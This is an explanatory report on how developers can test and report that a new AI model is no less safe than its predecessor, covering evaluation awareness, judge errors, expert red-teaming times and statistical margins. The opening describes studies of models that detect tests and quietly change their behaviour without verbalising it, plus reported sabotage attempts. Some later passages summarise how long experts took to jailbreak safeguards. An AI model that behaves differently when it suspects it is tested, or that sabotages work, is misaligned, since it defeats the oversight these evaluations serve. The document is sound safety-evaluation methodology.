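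To test methods for detecting test awareness that a model doesn't state, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, while leaving this out of its reasoning. They applied three families of methods to the model's internal activity, without using any knowledge of what the symbol meant, and none predicted the symbol reliably. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to write code in a slightly different style during tests. When they removed every detectable mention of a test from one model's reasoning, a 7-point difference in style remained. Both experiments used artificial models, but their results make it hard to treat a model's silence about a test as proof that it is unaware of it.

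The developer can make the test harder for the model to recognise. AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment to do this. Small changes to the instructions may also help. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that models' awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was and disappeared, even in capable models, when the researchers removed instructions that prompted the model to reflect on its own thinking.

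The developer can also run both models twice, once normally and once with an added sentence saying that this is a test. If the sentence cuts N's rate of harmful answers much more than O's, N's behaviour depends more on signs that it is being tested. If the sentence changes nothing, tests may not affect the model's behaviour, or the model may have already detected this one. Ordinary conversations are a useful control. In Donnelly and colleagues' results, 14% of the unmodified Qwen3.5-27B's responses to one set of harmful requests included a suggestion that someone was evaluating it, but so did 9.5% of its responses to real users' prompts. Some of those users may really have been testing the model, but the 9.5% makes the 14% much weaker evidence that the harmful requests looked like a test.

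None of these measures removes the problem, and the developer should say so in its claim. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.7 never actively continued an attempt at sabotage, while Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of cases. AISI names increasing evaluation awareness as a reason for caution about its results, including this apparent improvement. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give any assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model talked so often about being tested.

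### Test requests in the training data

A model may do well on a test because it saw the requests in training. This can happen by accident if the developer collects training text from the web and it includes a published test. It can also happen on purpose, when a safety team finds 80 requests O should have refused and trains N to refuse them. This is good for users, but N's score on those requests then mainly shows that the training worked on them.

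Descriptions of a test can affect its results even if the requests stay secret. Donnelly and colleagues cite evidence that models may score as safer when training has taught them how evaluations work, even if they never mention being tested. Their own experiment shows that a model can pick up behaviour from descriptions. They first taught their model to use its special symbol by training it on about 164,000 invented documents about a fictional family of models that used the symbol. One leaked report would contain far less text, but a well-known benchmark can generate a lot of discussion online.

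To check for leaks, the developer can search N's training data for the test requests, although this may miss paraphrases and translations. It should also write a fresh list after it has finished collecting N's training data, covering the same subjects at about the same difficulty, and run both models on both lists. Suppose the results are:

| Requests | O | N |
|---|---|---|
| Original list | 4.0% | 2.0% |
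| Fresh list | 4.5% | 4.2% |

O does half a percentage point worse on the fresh list, which suggests that the new requests are slightly harder. N does 2.2 points worse. The extra 1.7 points could mean that N learned to refuse the original requests specifically, or that the fresh list happens to contain subjects that N handles badly. The developer's claim is that N improves on O by at least half a point. On the fresh list the improvement is only 0.3 points, so the developer can't make the claim, regardless of the original result.

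## Stating who attacks, who judges and how expert they are

If a developer writes only that "experts tested both models", readers can't tell what the experts did, even if the developer sent O and N the same requests under the same conditions. The experts may have attacked the models, done the same tasks for comparison, marked the replies or checked the final claim. People who are excellent at one of these jobs can be very bad at another.

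| Role | Job | Skill it needs | Likely error without that skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Tries to get harmful replies from O and N | Experience of getting past safeguards | Both models look safer than they are |
| Human baseline | Does a task that the models also do | Ability at the task, and practice with the test's format | The models look too strong beside people |
| Judge | Decides whether a reply is harmful | Knowledge of the subject and of the written definition | Harmful replies count as harmless, or the reverse |
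| Reviewer | Checks whether the results support the claim | Statistics and test design | A faulty comparison reaches the public |

An attacker who gets N to answer a question about weapons may not know whether the answer is correct, and a weapons specialist who could tell might not have been able to get N to answer. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly warns that a model's compliance in AISI's own attack tests doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a beginner could use it.

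The developer should avoid giving one person conflicting roles. An attacker who marks their own attempts has a reason to count doubtful replies as successes, and a reviewer who helped build N has a reason to overlook a weak comparison.

For each role, the baseline record should give the number of people, their field and years of experience, any training for this test, the hours they worked, their pay, the tools they could use and their ties to the developer. Pay matters because a fixed fee per task, unlike an hourly rate, rewards people for finishing quickly, so the two can produce different scores.

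### Human experts in two recent benchmarks

A human baseline helps readers interpret a model's score on a dangerous task only if they know who the humans were. AISI took its baseline for biology and chemistry questions from people with PhDs or equivalent professional experience, such as four years in biosecurity policy. These experts scored 44% on troubleshooting questions, and AISI reports that the most advanced systems score almost 90% higher in relative terms, or a little over 80%. If AISI had recruited experts who scored 60%, the same systems would have scored less than 40% higher than them.

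Two benchmarks describe their experts in more detail. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave models and biologists three biology tasks that require programming. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with AI researchers on eight research problems. Its participants chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate model wrote the code with no indication of whether it was working for a human or a model.

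| | ABC-Bench | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least one year of molecular biology or cloning and two of Python | Research experience directly related to the task, and recent work at organisations such as OpenAI, NVIDIA or the University of Oxford |
| Number of experts | 9 to 13 results per task | 24 in all, at least 2 per task |
| Preparation | No feedback between tasks | 4 to 16 paid hours of reading about the field |
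| Time | Up to 5 hours per task | Up to 120 hours; the median expert worked 67 |
| Pay | $200 per task | $119 an hour on average |
| AI help | Forbidden | Forbidden for designing experiments and interpreting results |
| Human score | Mean and median expert | Best attempt at each task |

Liu and colleagues checked the biologists' CVs. They also enforced the ban on AI by checking screenshots of the biologists' work and comparing their answers with models' answers. If an expert secretly used a chatbot, the human baseline would measure the chatbot's performance instead.

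All the models that Liu and colleagues tested outperformed the median expert on the tasks they didn't refuse. But on one of those tasks, designing DNA fragments, the median expert did very badly. The 12 experts averaged 0.33 out of 1, and the published percentiles for each model imply that about seven scored close to zero, four scored about 0.75 and one scored 1. Every model beat the median on this task, but none beat the best expert.

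The biologists' low scores may reflect the test's design more than their ability. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that experts would normally design fragments with dedicated software or by hand rather than by writing a program, and that several made coding errors despite having two years of Python experience. They suggest that future tests let people use their usual tools, even if the models have different ones. They also think early feedback would have helped the experts spend their time better, and note that there is no agreed definition of an expert.

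TasteVal's rule puts the models at a much greater disadvantage, because it takes the best of at least two human attempts at each task but averages several runs for a model. Claude Opus 5.5 still needed less than half the experts' computing time to reach a comparable score (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37). The experts had prepared, but they seem to have kept learning the format as they worked. A monitoring model rejected proposals that were too vague to carry out, and its rejection rate was 69% lower in the last 10 hours of computing time than in the first 10. Rejections used no computing time, so Jaffe and Sherburn don't take them as clear evidence that the setup held people back. A practice task would still have been an easy precaution.

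A developer can exploit this choice in either direction. Comparing N with the best of many well-prepared experts makes it easier to show that N falls short of expert ability in a dangerous field. It is also easier to show that N makes fewer mistakes about drug doses than a pharmacist if the pharmacists have only ten minutes and no reference books. The developer should set the rule before anyone starts and publish every expert's score, along with the recruitment details specified in reporting standards such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025).

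### Expert hours as a measure of a safeguard

When testers eventually get past every safeguard, the success rate is the same for strong and weak ones, so AISI also reports how long its experts needed. In its example of two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to find an attack on the first that worked across a range of harmful biology requests. Finding such an attack on the second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

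This is good evidence that the second system was harder to attack, but the factor of 40 is less certain. AISI gives only one time for each system, and the time to a first success depends partly on luck. The 10-minute attack also relied on a weakness that was already public, so the time doesn't include the work of finding it. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to do what its expert did on the second system.

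The ratio between two models can change with the testers as well. Suppose that three groups attack O and N for up to 40 hours each:

| Testers | Time to succeed against O | Time to succeed against N |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in attacking language models | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Security staff new to language models | 15 hours | No success in 40 hours |
| Beginners | No success in 40 hours | No success in 40 hours |

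The specialists find N six times as hard to attack, the security staff find it at least 2.7 times as hard, and the beginners find no difference. The developer could publish any of these results as "expert testing" if it never described the testers.

The time an attack takes on one subject doesn't show how long it would take on another either. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, AISI's Davies (2025) gave about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The developer of N therefore can't use a long time on weapons requests to support a claim about fraud. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies and his team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Comparing that with the seven hours for biology doesn't show that safeguards had stopped improving, since the subjects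 differ and the team had gained experience in between.

The developer should record person-hours as well as elapsed time, because five people working for six hours put in 30 person-hours. It should also set the maximum time in advance and report unsuccessful attempts as, for example, "no success in 40 hours". Half of the testers should start with N, because if everyone attacks O first, they will bring what they learned to N.

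### How a judge's errors change the rates

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. If a model's true rate of harmful replies is r, the rate the developer should expect to measure is

measured rate = TPR × r + FPR × (1 − r).

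The first term counts the harmful replies that the judge catches and the second counts its false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can create a difference between two equally safe systems. In their example, both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The following error rates reproduce those figures:

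| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 80% | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46% |
| Second system | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 80% | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60% |

A developer that checked only the judge's overall accuracy would find nothing wrong and would report a gap of 14 points.

Even a judge with the same error rates on both models can distort the comparison. Suppose the true rate of harmful replies is 4% for O and 2% for N, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.02. Of O's 2,000 replies, 80 are harmful, and the judge flags 72 of them. It also flags about 38 of the 1,920 harmless replies, for a total of 110, or 5.5%. For N, it flags 36 of the 40 harmful replies and about 39 harmless ones, for a total of 75, or 3.8%. The measured rate therefore falls by only about a third, although the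 true rate halves.

The gap in percentage points survives better. Subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

measured gap = (TPR − FPR) × (r_O − r_N) = 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 points.

False alarms are a bigger problem for a claim about a fixed limit. The developer promised a rate below 1% for weapons, but with this judge, even a model that never gave a harmful answer would have a measured rate of about 2% and fail.

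The developer can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

r = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If the 4% and 2% in the announcement are the judge's counts, correcting them gives 2.3% for O and zero for N, so all 40 failures the judge counted for N could be false alarms. With an FPR of 1% instead of 2%, the corrected rates are 3.4% and 1.1%. The correction is therefore only as accurate as the developer's estimate of the FPR, and a check on 200 harmless replies would base that estimate on only about four false alarms.

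Unequal errors are worse because they can reverse the result. Suppose N often gives a cautious partial answer where O refused, and the judge mistakes these answers for harmful ones more often than it does refusals, so its FPR is 4% on N and still 2% on O. The measured rates are then 5.7% for N and 5.5% for O, although N's true rate is half of O's.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding that two judges, one based on rules and one on GPT-4, frequently misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that mistake on other models. They also cite evidence that model judges favour their own output, which is a good reason not to let a model judge a comparison between itself and another model.

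### What recent tests of model judges found

Developers use models as judges because people are too slow and expensive to mark every reply. Model judges often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. For *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts independently marked 700 replies and agreed on 93.4% of them. Three model judges agreed with one expert or the other on 88.5% to 97.1% of them.

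High agreement may not be enough when harmful replies are rare. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for models that process audio, people marked 500 replies and the researchers compared their verdicts with a model judge's:

| | Judge said safe | Judge said unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People said safe | 271 | 43 |
| People said unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The judge agreed with people on 90.8% of the replies. It caught 183 of 186 unsafe ones, a TPR of 98%, but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, an FPR of 14%. The researchers attribute the false alarms to replies that mentioned a dangerous topic without giving dangerous help. If O's true unsafe rate were 4% and N's were 2%, a judge with the same error rates would report 17.1% and 15.4%, so N's rate would appear to be only about a tenth lower than O's when it was actually half.

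The researchers conclude that the judge overstates risk and, if anything, understates how much their safeguard helps. The first claim follows from their data, but the second depends on the judge raising false alarms about equally often with the safeguard on and off. If the safeguard produced shorter refusals that mentioned the topic less, the judge might wrongly flag fewer of them and make the safeguard look better than it is.

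Other judges err in the opposite direction, missing violations more often than they raise false alarms. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, found this pattern in Grok, Gemini and Fanar under every prompt it tried. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by about 14 to 1 with one prompt, 20 to 1 with another and 5 to 1 when the prompt included examples. Changing the judge's instructions between testing O and testing N could therefore produce an apparent improvement by itself.

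A judge's reliability also depends on which model's replies it is judging. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared automated judges with people across five models and found that a GPT judge agreed with people especially poorly on replies from DeepSeek and Qwen3. Two newer judges gave attack success rates that differed by about 30% on the small versions of these models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B.

A judge's reliability also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that model judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. The researchers had no correct answers to compare with, so they measured how consistent the judges were with themselves and with one another. This method can show that some judgments are wrong, but it can't confirm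 that the rest are right. The developer of N should therefore check its judge separately on fraud, weapons and self-harm, and might expect the most trouble with fraud, where harmful and legitimate advice can look alike.

### Checking the judge

The definition of harm in the baseline record should include borderline examples and a rule for incomplete or wrong answers. Without a written definition, nobody can say how accurate a judge is, because there is no standard to check its verdicts against. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to provide the marking criteria and a specification of the judge, and to report how they trained the judge and controlled its quality.

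People who mark replies shouldn't know which model wrote them. The people who checked the judge for *SARSteer* couldn't see the model's name, whether the safeguard was on, or the judge's verdict. The developer can hide which model wrote each reply by mixing replies from O and N in random order and removing names and formatting that identify either model. Markers may still recognise N by its style, so the developer can ask them afterwards to guess which model wrote each reply, and report how often they were right.

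At least two people should mark each reply in the check independently, and the developer should report their disagreements before they discuss them. Raw agreement is a poor measure when harm is rare. A useless judge that called every reply harmless would agree with the truth on 98% of N's replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. The useless judge has p_o = p_e = 0.98, so its kappa is 0. The judge in *SARSteer* has p_o = 0.908 and p_e = 0.512, which gives 0.81.

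The developer should then report the judge's TPR and FPR separately for O and for N, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend for any system under comparison. When harmful replies are rare, the developer can remove most of the false alarms with little work by having human markers check every reply the judge flags. In the earlier example, that means 185 replies out of 4,000. If the markers make no mistakes, 72 harmful replies remain for O and 36 for N, and the halving is visible again. The markers should also receive some unflagged replies, so that they can't assume the judge flagged everything they see.

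Harmful replies that the judge misses are harder to find. The judge in that example missed 12 among the 3,815 replies it didn't flag, so a random sample of 400 unflagged replies would contain about one. The developer can also give the judge replies that experts already know are harmful and count how many it catches. It should draw these from both O and N where it can, because a judge that catches blatant examples from another model may miss subtler ones from N.

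If the judge is a model, the developer should fix its exact version, prompt and settings before testing. If the provider withdraws that version partway through, the replacement should mark all the saved replies again. Human judges may become stricter or more lenient over several weeks. The developer can check for this by including some early replies in later batches and comparing the marks.

A judge may also fail to give a verdict. In the tests for *UDHRBench*, one judge's safety filter blocked ratings of some answers, disproportionately those that violated human rights. A developer that dropped such replies would therefore understate the rate of harmful ones. It should report the number of unrated replies for O and N and have people rate them.

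## Deciding how much evidence is enough

Even if the judge never made a mistake, luck would still affect the counts for O and N. A different 2,000 requests on the same subjects would have given slightly different totals, and sending the same 2,000 again might have too. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, points out that when replies involve random sampling, one model's results can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Before testing, the developer therefore has to decide what difference is the smallest that matters, how many requests to send, how to analyze the results and when to stop.

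### Confidence intervals and paired requests

A confidence interval is a range around a measured result that allows for this kind of luck. The method behind the usual 95% interval gives a range that contains the true value in about 95 of every 100 tests. If O and N had received separate lists of n independent requests each, the interval for N's gain would be

(r_O − r_N) ± 1.96 × √[ r_O(1 − r_O)/n + r_N(1 − r_N)/n ],

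where r_O and r_N are the measured rates. The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the difference that luck alone would produce.

If O gives harmful replies to 4% of 2,000 requests and N to 2% of 2,000, the gain is 2.0 percentage points and the interval runs from 0.9 to 3.1. The whole interval is above the minimum gain of half a point that the developer promised. With the same rates but only 200 requests each (8 harmful replies against 4), the interval runs from −1.3 to 5.3. N could then be more than a point worse than O, so the result supports no claim, even though N's measured rate is half of O's.

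The developer can do better than this because it sent both models the same requests. Suppose that 25 requests got a harmful reply from both models, 55 only from O and 15 only from N. The 25 don't help to decide which model is safer. Writing b for the 55 and c for the 15,

gain = (b − c)/n and standard error = √[ b + c − (b − c)²/n ] / n.

The gain is still 2.0 points, but the interval narrows to between 1.2 and 2.8. With separate lists, the developer would have needed about 3,350 requests per model for the same precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired analysis wherever two models answer the same questions, because it usually improves precision without more data. It does so as long as the models tend to do badly on the same questions. The developer only has to keep the result for each request, not just the totals.

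All these intervals assume that the requests are independent, and test lists often contain ten wordings of one idea. When Miller allowed for questions that shared a passage of text, the standard error on one reading benchmark tripled. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction that divides the number of requests by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of wordings per idea and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the developer's 2,000 requests carry about as much information as 1,050 independent ones. The paired interval widens to 0.9 to 3.1, which cancels the whole benefit of pairing. Many evaluators seem to skip this step. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

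Repeated replies to one prompt cause a similar problem. Kaur discusses Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, which answered 328 harmful prompts five times each. Anthropic reported that four prompts, or 1.2%, had produced a reply worse than a standard refusal, with an interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. Users receive individual replies, but the rate per reply can't be calculated because Anthropic counted flagged prompts, not flagged replies. Extra replies also add less information than extra prompts. In one of Miller's examples, four replies per question halve the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of replies can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

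### How many requests, and when to stop

The developer can estimate in advance how many requests it needs:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / g².

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of succeeding, called its power, if the developer's expectations are right. The symbol g is the distance between the expected result and the value the developer has to rule out, and v is the variance of the difference on a single request. For O and N, v is roughly the share of requests on which exactly one model fails, or 3.5%. The developer can roughly estimate v from a small pilot.

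| What the developer wants to show | What it expects | g | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| N is at least 0.5 points better overall | N is 2 points better | 1.5 points | About 1,200 |
| N is at most 0.5 points worse on self-harm | N is 2 points better | 2.5 points | About 430 |
| N is at most 0.5 points worse on self-harm | N is exactly as safe as O | 0.5 points | About 11,000 |

The 2,000 requests are enough for the headline claim, but far too few for the promise about self-harm if N is only as safe as O on that subject. The developer should check whether it has enough requests before it makes the promise.

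Public test lists are often too small for comparisons like these. Kaur calculates that a test using AdvBench's 520 harmful prompts has a 23% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With HarmBench's 400 prompts, the chance is 19%. Reaching an 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

The developer also has to say when it will stop testing. If it checks the results after every 400 requests and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level, the chance of finding a difference between two equally safe models rises from 5% to about 14%. It can avoid this by waiting until it has results for all 2,000 requests. If it wants the option to stop early, it can divide the 5% among five planned checks, using a 1% level at each.

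### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

To show that N is better, the developer needs the whole interval for the gain to lie above zero, or above the half point it promised. To show that N is no worse, the developer starts by assuming that N is worse by at least the non-inferiority margin, and must then use the data to reject that assumption. The US drug regulator's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (FDA, 2016), explains both tests in terms of intervals.

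With a margin of 0.5 points, the possible results include these:

| N's rate minus O's (95% interval, in points) | What the developer can say |
|---|---|
| −2.8 to −1.2 | N is better |
| −0.4 to 0.3 | N is no worse, within the margin |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | N is worse, but by less than the margin |
| −1.5 to 1.5 | Nothing about which model is safer |

The last row shows the result for 600 self-harm requests if each model failed on ten that the other handled safely. The difference is zero and not significant, but N could be 1.5 percentage points worse. The third row is a legitimate result, although it looks contradictory, and a developer that gets it should report both parts.

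Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, give an example in which an update lowers a model's score by 0.20, four times the accepted loss of 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10. A developer that releases updates unless it detects unacceptable harm would release this one 56% of the time. If the developer required proof of non-inferiority, that would fall to less than 0.1%. The first rule also rewards bad testing, because a smaller and noisier test is less likely to detect harm.

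Under the second rule, a developer with a small test may have to keep O even though N is safer. When Zhang, Wu and Qian tried their procedure on a public set of handwritten digits, they had too little data to certify any update, so the procedure kept the old model in every run, even though one update had improved average accuracy.

### How medicine justifies a margin

To decide how much worse a new drug may be than an existing one, the FDA starts from the existing drug's benefit. In past trials, streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, reduced deaths after a heart attack by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 2.1. A new drug that was 2.1 points worse than streptokinase might therefore be no better than a placebo. The FDA decided that a new drug should keep at least half of that 2.1-point benefit, so it set the margin at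 1.05 points. A trial of reteplase ruled out an increase in deaths of that size compared with streptokinase, and the FDA approved it.

The developer could copy this method. In the earlier example, O gave harmful answers to 8% of requests without its filter and 4% with it, so the filter cut the rate by 4 percentage points. Requiring N to keep at least half of that reduction would allow a margin of 2 points, so N's rate could be as high as 6%. With a million harmful requests a week, N could then give 20,000 more harmful answers a week than O, which is hard to describe as "no less safe".

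The FDA's guidance is about whether drugs work, and it explicitly excludes their safety. The EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the European Union's drug regulator, does cover safety. It bases the margin on the increase in risk that would be clinically acceptable. It also warns that keeping a fraction of a large benefit doesn't make the loss of the rest acceptable. For the developer, this means asking how much harm the extra answers would do. Half a point is 5,000 answers a week. That may be tolerable for clumsy scam emails, but N's rate on weapons could go from 0.4% to 0.9% and still meet both of the developer's promises on that subject. Weapons need a smaller margin. (A margin that is acceptable once can also add up to a large decline if every new model uses it again.)

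For a safety claim, it is better not to base the margin on what the test can detect, because users will read "no less safe" as a statement about harm, not about the size of the test. The EMA's draft calls it bad practice to pick an arbitrary margin because a trial of feasible size can achieve it, and says it is better for the company to admit that it can't show what it hoped to. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions, uses a margin of 2 points of accuracy because that is about the smallest difference 2,000 items can show. It says so openly and advises using a smaller margin where errors would do serious harm.

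Careless work is also more dangerous in a test of "no worse", because mistakes that blur the difference between two drugs help the trial succeed, whereas they usually make a test of "better" fail. Suppose N's true rate is 5% and O's is 4%, and the judge misses half of the harmful replies. The measured rates are 2.5% and 2%, so the one-point difference shrinks to half a point. Drug researchers can guard against this by including a placebo group, where that is ethical, to check that the trial can detect a known effect. The developer can run O without its filter as a third system. If the test can't distinguish that version from the normal O, it shouldn't be used to claim that N is no worse.

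### Rare harms

For some harms, the developer hopes to see no failures. N might answer 520 requests about weapons without a harmful reply. How reassuring this is depends on how often an unsafe model would give such replies, and Kaur derives a formula for this relationship.

Compare two hypotheses. Either N has an unacceptable harm rate, p, or it has an acceptable one, r × p, where r is a fraction between 0 and 1. With r = 0.5, the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one. The probability of no harmful replies in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ under the first hypothesis and (1 − rp)ⁿ under the second. Their ratio, the likelihood ratio, is

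Λ = [ (1 − p) / (1 − rp) ]ⁿ.

A reader who starts with some odds that N is unsafe should multiply them by Λ after seeing the clean result. A Λ of 1 changes nothing, and a Λ of 0.1 cuts the odds tenfold. Let τ be the largest Λ that the developer will accept as sufficient evidence. Taking logarithms of Λ ≤ τ gives

n × ln[ (1 − p) / (1 − rp) ] ≤ ln τ.

When p is small, the logarithm on the left is close to −p(1 − r). Dividing by it reverses the inequality because it is negative:

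n ≥ −ln τ / [ p(1 − r) ].

The number of trials is therefore inversely proportional to the harm rate. These figures use the exact formula with r = 0.5:

| Unacceptable harm rate (p) | Clean trials to halve the odds (τ = 0.5) | Clean trials to cut them tenfold (τ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

The 520 clean replies are good evidence against a harm rate of 1%, but they do little to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. The likelihood ratio Λ for the higher rate over the lower is 0.77, so someone who thought the two equally likely would now put the chance of the higher rate at 44%, down from 50%.

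The choice of τ depends on what a mistake would cost. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds before testing are O₀, Kaur sets

τ = 1 / (L × O₀).

With even odds and L = 100, τ is 0.01. The developer then needs 915 clean trials if the rate is 1% and more than 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single harmful reply. If an unsafe model would fail on 0.1% of prompts, one harmful reply in 520 is stronger evidence than none, since it multiplies the odds by 1.54. At 1%, Kaur finds that the clean result is the stronger evidence, but a single failure also favors the lower rate, because an unsafe model would be expected to fail about five times. The harmful reply still proves that N can produce one.

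The paper is a preprint by a single author, and Kaur claims no new mathematics. The underlying result, by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, dates from 1983. It also gives a simpler way to report a clean test: with 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 3/n. For 520 requests, that is just under 0.6%. If the developer sends 600 weapons requests, it can claim a rate below 1% at this level of confidence with one harmful reply but not with two. (This treats the judge as perfect. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a version for imperfect ones.)

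The formula assumes independent trials, so a test set that includes paraphrases of the same request needs more trials than the formula gives. The choice of r matters less than whether the test requests resemble what attackers will send. Even an acceptable rate of zero would only halve the numbers in the table, but if the requests are unrepresentative, even ten thousand clean replies don't put an upper bound on the risk from real attacks.

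### When no benchmark is large enough

For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 requests, enlarging the benchmark is an inefficient way to gather evidence. Kaur suggests tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, which divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the same reduction takes about 4,400 benchmark prompts with no harmful responses. If the team would also succeed against 85% of safe models, its failure cuts the odds by only a third.

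Those percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. To estimate the first, the developer has to have the same team attack a model known to have the dangerous ability. The second requires a model known to be safe, which is harder to find. A campaign of hundreds of prompts still counts as one trial, because the attackers learn from each reply. A developer that counted every prompt as a trial would greatly exaggerate its evidence. If N recognises the test and hides its ability, the failed campaign is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

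*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model would give a harmful reply by sampling from less safe versions of it, in which such replies are more common, and correcting for the difference. This takes far fewer samples than waiting for the original model to fail. But the estimate is for a given request, so the developer still has to know which requests people will send.

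The developer could also count a more common event that tends to precede the harm, such as a partly useful answer about weapons. This raises p and makes a test feasible, but the developer must show that fewer partial answers mean fewer dangerous ones. Uplift trials and expert estimates can also serve as evidence, although Kaur hasn't worked out how much they should change the odds. If none of this is available, the developer should report the upper limit that its test supports and say that it can't rule out failures at a lower rate.

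### Many harms and many candidates

Whether the developer has to correct for the extra false positives that come from testing many harms depends on its claim.

A developer that tests for ten harms and plans to announce whichever ones improved needs to correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each of the ten has to meet a 0.5% level. Holm's method is slightly less strict. The developer ranks the results from smallest to largest p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the models were equally safe. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9 and so on, and the developer stops at the first result that fails.

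If the developer claims that N is no worse on *every* harm, it can test each harm at the usual significance level, without correcting for the number of tests. N must pass every test, so a model that is unacceptably worse on fraud could succeed only if it passed the fraud test by chance. However, requiring N to pass every test reduces statistical power. If N has an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it has a 51% chance of passing all of three tests and an 11% chance of passing all of ten.

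When a developer tests for significant harm, correcting for multiple tests makes harm harder to detect and can make the developer more likely to release a harmful update. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated an update that slightly exceeded the accepted loss on one of 32 groups of examples. A developer that tested for significant harm and corrected for 32 tests released this update 99.7% of the time. One that required non-inferiority on all 32 groups released it 2.6% of the time.

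Testing more candidate models raises the chance that an unacceptable one passes. When the same researchers tested 100 unacceptable candidates on the same data without correcting for the number of tests, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. A developer with several versions of N should choose one using separate development data, then test only that version on new requests. If that version fails, the developer keeps O. The developer can repair N and try again, but the repaired model needs new requests or a plan for repeated testing that the developer fixed beforehand.

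### Registering the analysis

A developer registers an analysis by depositing a dated plan where it can't change the plan without anyone noticing. Researchers are expected to do this for drug trials, but Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calls it "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to say which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered that interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. Registering with a third party suits a developer that doesn't want to make its test requests public.

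Gringras registered a study of whether agent software changes a model's safety scores, with a margin of 2 points in either direction and Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. The study covers six models and 60,112 scored replies. One kind of software lowered the average score by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within the margin. Without a margin fixed beforehand, a reader could have called that drop either dangerous or trivial. The average can still hide large changes in individual models. With another kind of software, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on a test of flattering the user, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher.

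Gringras added a sixth model, changed the main statistical method and replaced the registered questions about flattery after discovering that they measured something else. Readers can check each change to the plan against a published log. *IatroBench* departed substantially from its plan, which promised a structured evaluation of every reply in the main run and excluded pilot data. Only 245 of the 3,600 replies received that evaluation, and the researchers included pilot data. Even with these departures disclosed, the results are weaker evidence than the original plan would have given.

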